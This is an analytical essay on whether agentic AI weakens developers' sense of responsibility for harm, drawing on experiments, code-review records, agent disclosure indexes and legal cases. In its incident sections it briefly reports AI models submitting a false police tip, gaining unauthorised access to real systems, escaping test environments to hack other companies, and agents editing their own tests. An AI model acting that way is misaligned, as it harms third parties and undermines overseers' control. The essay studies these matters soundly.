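None of the studies compared their participants with developers whose work reaches people without an automated intermediary. A bridge designer or an author of ordinary accounting software might also say that the client has the final responsibility. No researcher asked the same developer about the same harm both when a program followed her instructions exactly and when it chose its own steps. Without these comparisons, the studies show that many developers place responsibility for harm elsewhere, but not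 that they do so because of the automation. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed, compared with 106 that used interviews.

Few of these people could have released an agentic system, because the interviews by Nichol and colleagues and by Hagtvedt and colleagues took place by 2020, and the survey by Baldwin and colleagues in 2024. Many participants built tools that gave a prediction, translation or recommendation to a person, who then decided what to do. They most often held that person responsible. When an assistant sends emails on its own, the developer may feel more responsible because no human makes the final decision, or may hold the assistant responsible instead.

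## What engineers do: field experiments and the record of deployed agents

Developers may describe themselves in interviews as more careful, or more helpless, than they are at work. Records of their work avoid that problem but rarely show how the developers felt. The most informative record comes from an experiment, because the researchers assigned the engineers to their working conditions.

### Four hundred engineers and a biased dataset

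Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions, which the researchers compared with the people's real scores. They also tested whether the predictions differed for applicants who differed only in gender.

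The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. Three groups got realistically flawed training data, in which the people were not representative of those the program would judge.

| What the engineers got | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flawed data | This was the comparison group |
| Sound data | Bias fell, and engineers worked longer |
| Flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Predictions became more accurate, but mainly because they were less erratic |
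| Flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw | Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the programs came out worse than with the reminder alone |

A reminder can improve a program's accuracy without reducing its bias much, because average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. Suppose a program underrates women by 6 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8. Its average squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. If a reminder makes the engineer more thorough and the standard deviation falls to 6, the average squared error falls to 72, but the program still underrates women by 6 points.

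Cowgill and colleagues also varied the rewards for good performance within each group. Engineers with sound data responded more to these incentives, and their extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The engineers with flawed data probably responded less because they could see that another hour would achieve little, but someone who saw only the hours worked might have concluded that they cared less.

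The experiment did not try to change how responsible the engineers felt. The reminder comes closest, since it may have persuaded some of them that bias was their problem, but it may also have told them something they didn't know. Every engineer built a program, so there was no comparison group without an automated intermediary. The predictions didn't decide whether anyone got a job, so the engineers had no downstream harm to feel responsible for.

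In a 2024 study, Román Almánzar and colleagues linked programmers' sense of social responsibility and their moral imagination to their intention to correct bias. This is some evidence that feelings matter, but programmers who intend to correct bias may not succeed. Most of the engineers who received the guide from Cowgill and colleagues failed to apply it, and some of them may well have wanted to. The obvious next step is to give the same programmers both the questionnaire and the programming task.

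### Reviewing what an agent wrote

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

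Reverts are a poor measure of care, though, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that rapid growth in the number of changes can lower the share that are reverts. They estimate that AI use multiplied the number of reverts per developer by 1.4 and the number of bug fixes by 2.6. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new.

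Nobody would have reverted the office engineer's default either, because the emails went out as the software allowed and the person they hurt was not a customer. Reverts record only harm that the company notices and wants to undo, so they miss much of the harm downstream.

The company's review records reveal more about how carefully people checked the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
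|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. But the number that received a written comment also grew, by about two thirds. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. The average change got less attention, but reviewers may have been as conscientious as ever. An approval without comment looks the same in the records whether the reviewer was diffusing responsibility, by assuming the AI had already caught any problems, or had run out of time.

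He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. They were no less likely to get a human review. This is the study's most useful comparison for our question because the employer, author and deadline pressure were largely the same. If reviewers had relaxed because a machine had written the code, we would expect fewer comments. However, the company's labels were not random, and the comparison can't show whether the developers who instructed the agents read the code before sending it to colleagues.

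Evidence from other organisations is less encouraging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a human review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Some of this gap may reflect which developers use AI and which changes they use it for.

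By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-written changes and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers therefore seem to have become less thorough in general, although some of the other changes probably contained undetected AI-written code.

### What developers publish about their agents

Developers supervise coding agents, at least in principle. Agents that companies have released act for customers, and outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish about them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

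For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card (a document on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Developers reported capability test results for nine. Staufer and colleagues asked every company to correct its entry within four weeks, but got substantive comments on only four agents.

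All four agents with their own system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also make the models inside them. None came from a company that, like the office engineer's, builds an agent on a model it rents. We would expect this if such companies regard safety as the model maker's job, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed did. But it may also be because the model makers are large and closely watched, and have staff whose job is to write these documents.

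Some developers openly pass safety work to their customers. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally make safeguards optional, and business platforms tend to leave customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. On one business platform, HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Each can therefore reasonably say that the other was better placed to prevent a particular harm.

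The office engineer's default is not unusual. Some browser agents ask for approval only before steps that their makers consider high-risk, such as making payments and logging in. This rule protects the user's money and accounts better than it protects a stranger who receives a false email from the agent.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" safety evidence. The word may be too strong, because the index records only what is public. A company that tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private would look the same in the index as one that never tested it. Publishing a long document also doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

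### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic also disclosed a second case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

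Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. The police objected to the delay and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (quoted in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The 81 days include the time spent finding the tip and the time spent deciding what to do about it. Even staff who felt fully responsible could not have reported something nobody had noticed. How quickly a company notices depends on its monitoring, which depends on decisions people made months earlier, when there was no victim to think about.

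The title of Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, is accurate, since nobody at the company wanted the tip, but it attributes the actions to the model. People at Anthropic had decided to let a model perform tasks on random live websites, some of which were likely to have real people at the other end. Like the office engineer, they could have foreseen that the model might send somebody a false message, if not this particular one.

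In its response, the company addressed that earlier decision. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The changes a company makes after an incident may be better evidence of what it thinks was within its control than its wording is.

In July, Anthropic had described a different set of incidents in terms of human error. Some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. This is the problem of many hands again, because two organisations and a model all contributed to the result.

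Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that stops a test and alerts a human if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The safeguard works even if the person running the test is tired, rushed or indifferent. The company may have built it because people felt responsible, or equally because it wanted to avoid another embarrassing disclosure.

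### A chatbot that answered for itself

Companies sometimes go further and deny liability for what their software tells people. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website had said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. According to another page on the site, customers could not claim the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

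The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees, because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. On that argument, it would not have been liable for a human clerk's mistake either, so the case is weak evidence that a machine makes people disown responsibility. People often cite it as a case in which a company blamed its AI, but the description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is the tribunal's interpretation of an argument that the airline did not explain.

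The case shows that a company's legal position can be far from what its staff say. A year before the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The employee who later represented the airline before the tribunal denied liability. We don't know how responsible either of them felt, and the decision does not mention the people who built the chatbot.

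### Asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included senior executives. We would not expect many AI developers to ask for outside help in controlling their own industry if working at a distance from harm made them indifferent to it.

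A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this case a strong feeling and a costly action went together, though feeling a breach viscerally is not quite the same as feeling responsible for it.

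akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories and their comments on the day of publication. Some of the comments express something close to felt responsibility. A Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A manager at Anthropic called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Two others at Anthropic described how much of their own work AI models now do, and both wanted a way to slow down. Working through a machine had evidently not stopped them from worrying about where the work might lead.

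Many more of the comments are about competition. An Anthropic engineer wrote that the pace of AI puts pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety". This echoes the engineers who told interviewers that they felt responsible but powerless, though the comment could also be a way of placing responsibility on rivals and governments.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game de Melo and colleagues used in their car experiments. A company's staff could feel fully responsible for the risk and still conclude that if only their company slowed down, it would mostly help a less careful rival.

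We can't tell from the statement how common these worries are. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes an early count that put signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The staff numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the proposal, not seen it yet or had nothing to do with building AI.

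Many employees also risked little by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so almost a quarter apparently saw some risk in being identified. Asking a government for help is also very different from delaying one's own product, and an engineer could sign the statement and still drop an approval step the same day.

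### Different causes, the same record

Suppose the office engineer's firm releases the assistant without testing what it tells strangers, and publishes nothing about safety. She may have felt less responsible because the model would write the emails. But a rival may have been about to release a similar product, her manager may have set the date, or a lawyer may have advised the firm not to publish test results that could be used against it in court. In each case, an outsider would see the same untested product and the same lack of published safety information.

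A record can distinguish between these explanations only if it is more likely under one than under another. In an invented example, 80% of firms whose developers feel less responsible publish no safety results, and 75% of other firms publish none either. If a firm were equally likely to belong to either group, learning that it had published none would raise the probability that its developers feel less responsible from 50% to only about 52% (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.75)). In the actual record, 25 of 30 agents lack published results, so missing results are too common to be strong evidence about any one developer.

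Selective disclosure can make careful companies look worse. If two companies each have ten incidents, and one finds and reports eight while the other finds two and reports one, the first looks eight times as dangerous. We know about the Philadelphia tip partly because Anthropic told the police. A company that never checked what its models had done on other people's websites would have had nothing to report.

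Internal records could help more than public ones if researchers used them as He and colleagues did, to compare the same people's work under the same pressures. For example, they could take the features one team released for the same deadline and compare how thoroughly the engineers tested those that follow fixed rules and those in which a model chooses what to do. A model is less predictable, so engineers who were equally conscientious about both should test it more. If they tested it less, competition and deadlines would be poor explanations, because both kinds of feature faced them. The engineers might still have lacked a good way to test the model, so the researchers would also need to ask them why they stopped testing.

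## From feeling less responsible to making laxer safety choices

Engineers' records rarely show why a firm released an agent without testing it properly. If the reason is that a machine made the developers feel less responsible, four things have to be true.

1. An automated intermediary makes people feel less responsible for harm that passes through it.
2. An agentic system is such an intermediary for the developer who builds it.
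3. Developers' safety choices depend on how responsible they feel.
4. Nothing else, such as a manager or the threat of a lawsuit, makes up for the lost feeling.

Together these imply that developers make laxer safety choices for agents than for software that only follows fixed rules. But each may be only partly true, in which case the effect shrinks at every step. Suppose a machine lowers felt responsibility by half a standard deviation, and safety choices follow feelings as closely as online bullying follows moral disengagement. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying* reports a correlation of 0.341 for the latter, based on 38,425 people, mostly in samples of adolescents. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, safety choices would shift by only about 0.17 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.341). That could matter across an industry but would be too small to notice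 by watching one team.

### Whether developers feel less responsible

Nyilasy and colleagues provide the main evidence against the claim that machines make people feel less responsible. Their participants gave the human a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even though people tend to distrust AI and like to shift blame away from themselves. Having an AI teammate raised an employee's share by about 14 points when the team had falsified customers' finances, only slightly more than when the team had mixed up file numbers.

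However, a person can have a larger share of the responsibility and still feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators felt less responsible when they shared a decision with a computer than when they decided alone. Nyilasy and colleagues also limit their theory to teams, and the office engineer is not her assistant's teammate.

A machine might also make people feel more responsible because someone has to program it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses this possibility using the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A judge can balance competing ideas of fairness without saying how, but whoever writes the software has to put the compromise into code. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that weigh many considerations without revealing how. The office assistant is a mixture of both,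 because the engineer had to choose the payment limit but never had to set a confidence threshold for telling someone that a supplier has closed.

The claim that an agent is an intermediary for its developer is harder to assess, because developers of earlier tools often had a clinician or another user to blame. When an agent acts by itself, it replaces that person as something the developer can blame. If people and machines reduce our sense of responsibility about equally, as Kirchkamp and Strobel's ratings suggest, the developer should feel about as responsible as before.

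The better comparison is with software that acts on fixed rules, such as a program that emails a reminder when an invoice is 30 days late. The programmer decided what it would send and when, and nobody else made a choice in between. An agent adds an intermediary. We should therefore expect the sense of responsibility to fall most among engineers who used to write such rules and now configure agents, and least among those who used to build tools that advised people.

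### Moral disengagement at work

Research on moral disengagement in ordinary jobs gives some support to the third claim, that safety choices depend on felt responsibility. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combined earlier studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* and found that employees who disengaged more committed more misconduct, did their jobs less well and were less likely to do helpful things that weren't required. Lower moral awareness, weaker moral judgement and less anticipated guilt statistically accounted for the link with misconduct, as Bandura's theory predicts.

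Some of the studies measured disengagement as a lasting tendency and others as a reaction to a particular situation. Ogunfowora and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how strongly disengagement was related to misconduct. This gives some support to the argument about agents, which assumes that the same engineer disengages more when a machine stands between her and the harm. But diffusion of responsibility was less strongly related to misconduct than euphemistic labelling was. This result is preliminary because few studies looked at the mechanisms separately. If it holds up, a euphemism such as "seamless" for a process with no approval step could do more damage than letting a model write the emails.

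Self-reports are a weakness of this research. For *The role of propensity to moral disengagement* (Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues, 2025), 405 employees described their attitudes, personalities and performance in a single questionnaire. Those more prone to moral disengagement reported slightly worse performance (a correlation of −0.16). They were also less conscientious (−0.23), and conscientious people reported better performance (0.42). Holding conscientiousness constant would weaken the correlation between disengagement and performance to about −0.07. When the researchers accounted for a wider range of personality traits, disengagement still helped to explain performance, but only modestly.

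Self-report can't explain everything, though. *Why employees do bad things*, by Moore and colleagues, introduced a widely used eight-item scale. People's scores predicted both their decisions to commit fraud and the unethical behaviour their co-workers and supervisors reported.

A bigger difficulty is that the scale measures general attitudes, not responsibility for a particular product. One example item in *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* is that people aren't to blame for technically wrong acts if all their friends do the same. The misconduct in that study included daydreaming and deliberately working slowly. An engineer could disagree with the item, work hard all day and still decide that outgoing emails don't need approval.

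Misconduct may also cause disengagement, which then leads to more misconduct. *Withstanding moral disengagement* (2022) examined this pattern and did not find it among employees who were highly confident of regulating their own moral conduct. For others, one risky release might make the next easier, because they have already found a way to excuse it.

These studies therefore don't quite establish that feeling less responsible makes people behave worse. In experiments such as Bandura, Underwood and Fromson's, researchers randomly assigned people to share responsibility and found that they behaved worse, but didn't measure how responsible they felt. Researchers who did measure disengagement mostly compared people who already differed, and all 38 results in the cyberbullying review are correlations. None of these studies changed how responsible people felt while keeping everything else about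 their situation the same.

The timing of guilt could also mislead researchers who study developers. In *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who morally disengaged more expected less guilt before misconduct but felt more guilt and shame after it. The pattern also held when they measured cheating objectively. One likely reason is that these people had done more to feel guilty about. An engineer who felt no guilt when she set the default could therefore feel terrible when she hears about the upholsterer. Researchers who interviewed her only then would conclude that the machine had not reduced the responsibility she felt.

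The most serious objection to the third claim is that employees may follow their organisation rather than their own feelings. Fida (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, argues that research on personal disengagement overlooks this social influence on misconduct. Personnel Today describes research in which a shared culture of excusing wrongdoing explained how likely employees were to take part in unethical practices or keep quiet about them. Its best-known example is Volkswagen, where managers and engineers built and concealed a device to cheat emissions tests. The device did what its makers intended, so their misconduct did not depend on an autonomous machine.

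Individuals still make each choice, but workplace culture leaves some of them more discretion than others. Volkswagen's engineers worked on a deception that managers took part in. The office engineer chose a default that hardly anyone else thought about, so her sense of responsibility probably influenced the result more than the Volkswagen engineers' did.

### When a weaker feeling changes a decision

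An invented example shows how much difference a weaker feeling could make. Suppose a confirmation step would cost the engineer's firm 1,500 and reduce the chance of a 100,000 loss to other people by 2 percentage points. The step would save those people 2,000 on average. Let w be the weight the engineer gives to their losses compared with the firm's costs. She adds the step if

2,000w > 1,500

which means that w has to exceed 0.75. If her weight falls from 1 to 0.8, she still adds the step. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, nothing changes either, because she was already going to leave it out. Her choice changes only if the fall takes her past 0.75, for example from 0.8 to 0.7.

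Among many engineers, some will usually be close to the threshold. If their weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, half of them add the step. If every weight then falls by 0.1, only 30% add it.

Some safety choices are also a matter of degree. Suppose a new feature has an expected loss to others of 16,000, and each day of testing costs 900 and halves the loss that remains. An engineer who gives others' losses a weight of 1 tests for four days, since the fourth day still saves others 1,000. With a weight of 0.5, she stops just one day earlier, which doubles the remaining expected loss from 1,000 to 2,000.

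Liability can take the place of concern for others. If the firm expects to pay a share s of the loss as compensation, the engineer counts that share in full as a cost to the firm and gives the rest her usual weight. She then adds the confirmation step if

2,000s + 2,000w(1 − s) > 1,500

| Share of the loss the firm expects to pay | Weight above which she adds the step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.72 |
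| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0 |

If the firm expects to pay more than three quarters of the loss, even an engineer who doesn't care about other people adds the step. But that expected share has to account for the chance that the firm never pays. The upholsterer would have to find out why two customers left, trace the emails to the assistant and win a claim. If one in ten such victims recovers the full loss, the firm's expected share is only a tenth, and the threshold barely changes.

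The engineer's estimate of the risk matters as much as the weight she gives to strangers. With a weight of 1 she should add the step, but if she persuades herself that it would cut the risk by only 1 percentage point, she will value it at 1,000 and leave it out, even though she cares about strangers as much as before. Hüholt and Szech's participants thought better of AI when they could delegate to it, which suggests that such convenient estimates are a real danger.

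### What could make up for the lost feeling

Liability is one reason to doubt the fourth claim, that nothing else makes up for a weaker sense of responsibility. Having to explain oneself to others is another, though the research on it is mixed. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. People think more self-critically when they expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, provided they don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

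According to Tetlock, people who know what their audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate a range of objections. A product manager who has complained for months about approval prompts is therefore a poor audience for the engineer. She would learn more by presenting the default before release to an experienced colleague from another team whose opinion she can't guess. A review after an incident comes too late to help her choose the default, and may only lead her to defend it.

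These results may not carry over directly to firms. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies, where accountability had considerably different effects from those in the laboratory. It could lead people to emphasise whatever was acceptable to those they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects in earlier studies, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. If a firm made engineers answer for every blocked release but not for damage to strangers, accountability would make them laxer about safety.

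According to a published National Academies discussion of intelligence analysts, accountability can change what people say they think or how they actually think. An engineer could learn to write "we considered the risks to third parties" in every release document without considering them. One way to check whether the engineer's thinking has changed is to see whether the defaults change as well as the documents.

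Naming the engineer who owns a decision counters the excuse that it belonged to the whole team, but the name may have little effect if nobody will assess the decision. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports an experiment in which people who could be identified and expected to be evaluated rated themselves less flatteringly because they thought about their weaknesses. This suggests that a firm should pair the engineer's name on a default with a date for someone to review how it has worked.

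Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, recommend similar steps for teams that use coding agents. A team would record which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it. Named people would own the tests, because an agent can edit the tests meant to check its work. The team would also list the choices an agent must not make alone, such as how long to keep users' data. They note that nobody has tried these recommendations with software teams.

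On-call duty, where engineers take turns answering alarms outside working hours, makes them deal with some of the consequences of their own bad decisions. It works only for failures that set off an alarm, such as a crashed server. A polite email containing a false statement about an upholsterer sets off no alarm, so the firm would have to sample outgoing messages or give strangers an easy way to complain, and show the complaints to the engineer.

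Such complaints would also give her some contact with the people her product affects, which might make her feel more responsible. Contact seemed to do this for some of the developers Hagtvedt and colleagues interviewed, though interviews can't show that the contact caused the feeling.

How a firm treats its staff may also matter. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that abusive supervision and office politics were strongly related to disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment protected against it relatively weakly. Removing an abusive manager might therefore do more good than appointing an inspiring head of ethics.

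Cowgill and colleagues tested better data, a reminder, a technical guide and incentives on engineers, but not as ways to make them feel more responsible. The accountability experiment with advertising staff resembles a workplace more closely than most laboratory studies do, but its participants weren't engineers.

Lawsuits, complaints and lost sales can make up for a weaker feeling of responsibility, so the claim that nothing does is too strong. But they protect customers much better than strangers. The upholsterer, unlike the furniture shop, has no subscription to cancel. If felt responsibility matters, we would expect developers to neglect safeguards for third parties more than safeguards for users. The browser agents that ask for approval before payments but not before sending messages fit this prediction, although their makers may simply have thought that payments were riskier.

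### When it is reasonable to feel less responsible

Someone with less control over an outcome is often less responsible for it and ought to feel that way. A weaker feeling of responsibility is therefore not always a loss, though the argument so far has treated it as one. Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap.

Danaher discusses tragic choices, in which a person has two conflicting obligations and can't meet both. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will feel guilty about the one who dies, even if nobody could have chosen better. People can pretend that such choices aren't tragic, or accept responsibility and suffer for it. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but that person bears the burden, as content moderators do when they look at disturbing posts so that others don't have to. A machine can make the choice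 without suffering. Danaher thinks we get this benefit only if we don't insist on tracing responsibility for the choice back to a person.

The obvious reply is that people still control whether to build, release or use the machine. Danaher considers a version by the philosopher Di Nucci, who holds that if a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

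Danaher accepts that people are responsible for deciding to delegate but denies that this makes them responsible for everything that follows. Two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field may act blamelessly in taking the dispute to an arbitrator, even if the arbitrator's decision is open to criticism. Danaher adds that in a truly tragic case, perhaps nobody should be held responsible for the outcome anyway, so delegation loses nothing of value.

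This defence doesn't help the office engineer much. Danaher limits it to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable. The engineer had to weigh fewer prompts for customers against fewer false emails to strangers, and a confirmation step would have met most of both aims with modest drawbacks. She also couldn't claim her system was reliable without testing it. Danaher's argument might excuse the developer of a well-tested hospital system for a particular painful allocation, but it wouldn't excuse a developer who skipped the tests.

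Danaher also distinguishes responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what someone should do next. The engineer can reasonably feel less to blame for one email that nobody could have predicted. But when she sets the default, the email hasn't been sent yet, and her duty is to make such emails less likely. Her lack of control over the wording of each message is a reason to add a check, and it doesn't weaken that duty.

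A few comparisons help to tell a reasonable feeling from a convenient one, which can be hard. If the engineer takes credit when the assistant solves a problem in a way she didn't foresee, she should also accept some blame when it causes one. If she excuses herself but would blame a colleague for the same default, she is probably too easy on herself. It also matters whether she lost control or gave it up, for example by never looking at the outgoing mail.

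Danaher describes how Rubel and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. Facebook promised to change the system but denied responsibility, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", because the company controlled the system and profited from it. Danaher would prevent such abuse by making people explain openly why a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. A social insurance fund could compensate victims of unforeseen harm. The fund would help the upholsterer, but it would give the engineer no reason to add the confirmation step if her firm paid nothing extra for causing more claims.

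### A direct test

Researchers have tested parts of the argument separately, but no one seems to have tested it directly. To do so, researchers would randomly assign developers to release either an agent or ordinary software, and record both how responsible the developers felt and what they did to protect other people.

Cheong and colleagues come closest in an agenda published in November 2026 and drawn from 33 philosophy papers. They propose asking whether phrases such as "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy agents. An experiment could give people an incident report worded to say either that the agent decided to email the customers or that the default settings allowed the email. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would measure how readers assign responsibility, not whether developers who use such phrases feel less responsible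 or test less.

Two other questions on Cheong and colleagues' agenda are closer to conduct. They ask whether developers who rely on coding agents for a long time stop noticing ethical choices, and whether a label crediting an agent as co-author changes how carefully people review its code. Both questions concern developers who use an agent to write software, not developers whose agent later deals with strangers.

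A fuller test could reuse the confirmation step. Professional engineers would each prepare a program that sends messages, and a real stranger's payment would depend on those messages. Half the engineers would get a program that follows fixed rules, and half would get one that uses a language model to word the messages. The researchers would select a rule set and a model that had made harmful mistakes equally often in trials, and tell both groups the rate. Each engineer would then state the most they would pay, from their own fee, for a check that saves the stranger $20 on average. The researchers would draw a price at random and add the check at that price if the engineer had offered at least that much, so engineers would have no reason to misstate their maximum.

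The researchers should ask for a maximum price because a weaker feeling of responsibility would change a yes-or-no decision only for engineers near the threshold. An engineer who would pay up to $16 has a weight of 0.8. If engineers with the fixed rules would pay up to $16 on average and those with the model only $14, the model would have lowered the average weight from 0.8 to 0.7. The researchers should also ask what error rate the engineers expect, because those with the model may have persuaded themselves that it is safer than the trials showed. They should keep payments and offers anonymous so that fear of blame can't explain the result.

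A lower price for the model would not prove that a weaker sense of responsibility caused it. To test that, the researchers could have some engineers in each group first write down which of their own decisions might affect the stranger, while others write about decisions that affect only the program's speed. If the first exercise made engineers feel more responsible and also raised their offers, that would support the claim that felt responsibility influences safety choices. The exercise might also alert them to risks they had overlooked, which is another reason to ask what error rate they expect.

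Finding enough engineers would be difficult. The researchers would need about 540 in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. With 400 engineers in total, roughly as many as Cowgill and colleagues had, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If a smaller study found no difference, there could still be a modest effect, which is what the existing evidence gives us most reason to expect.
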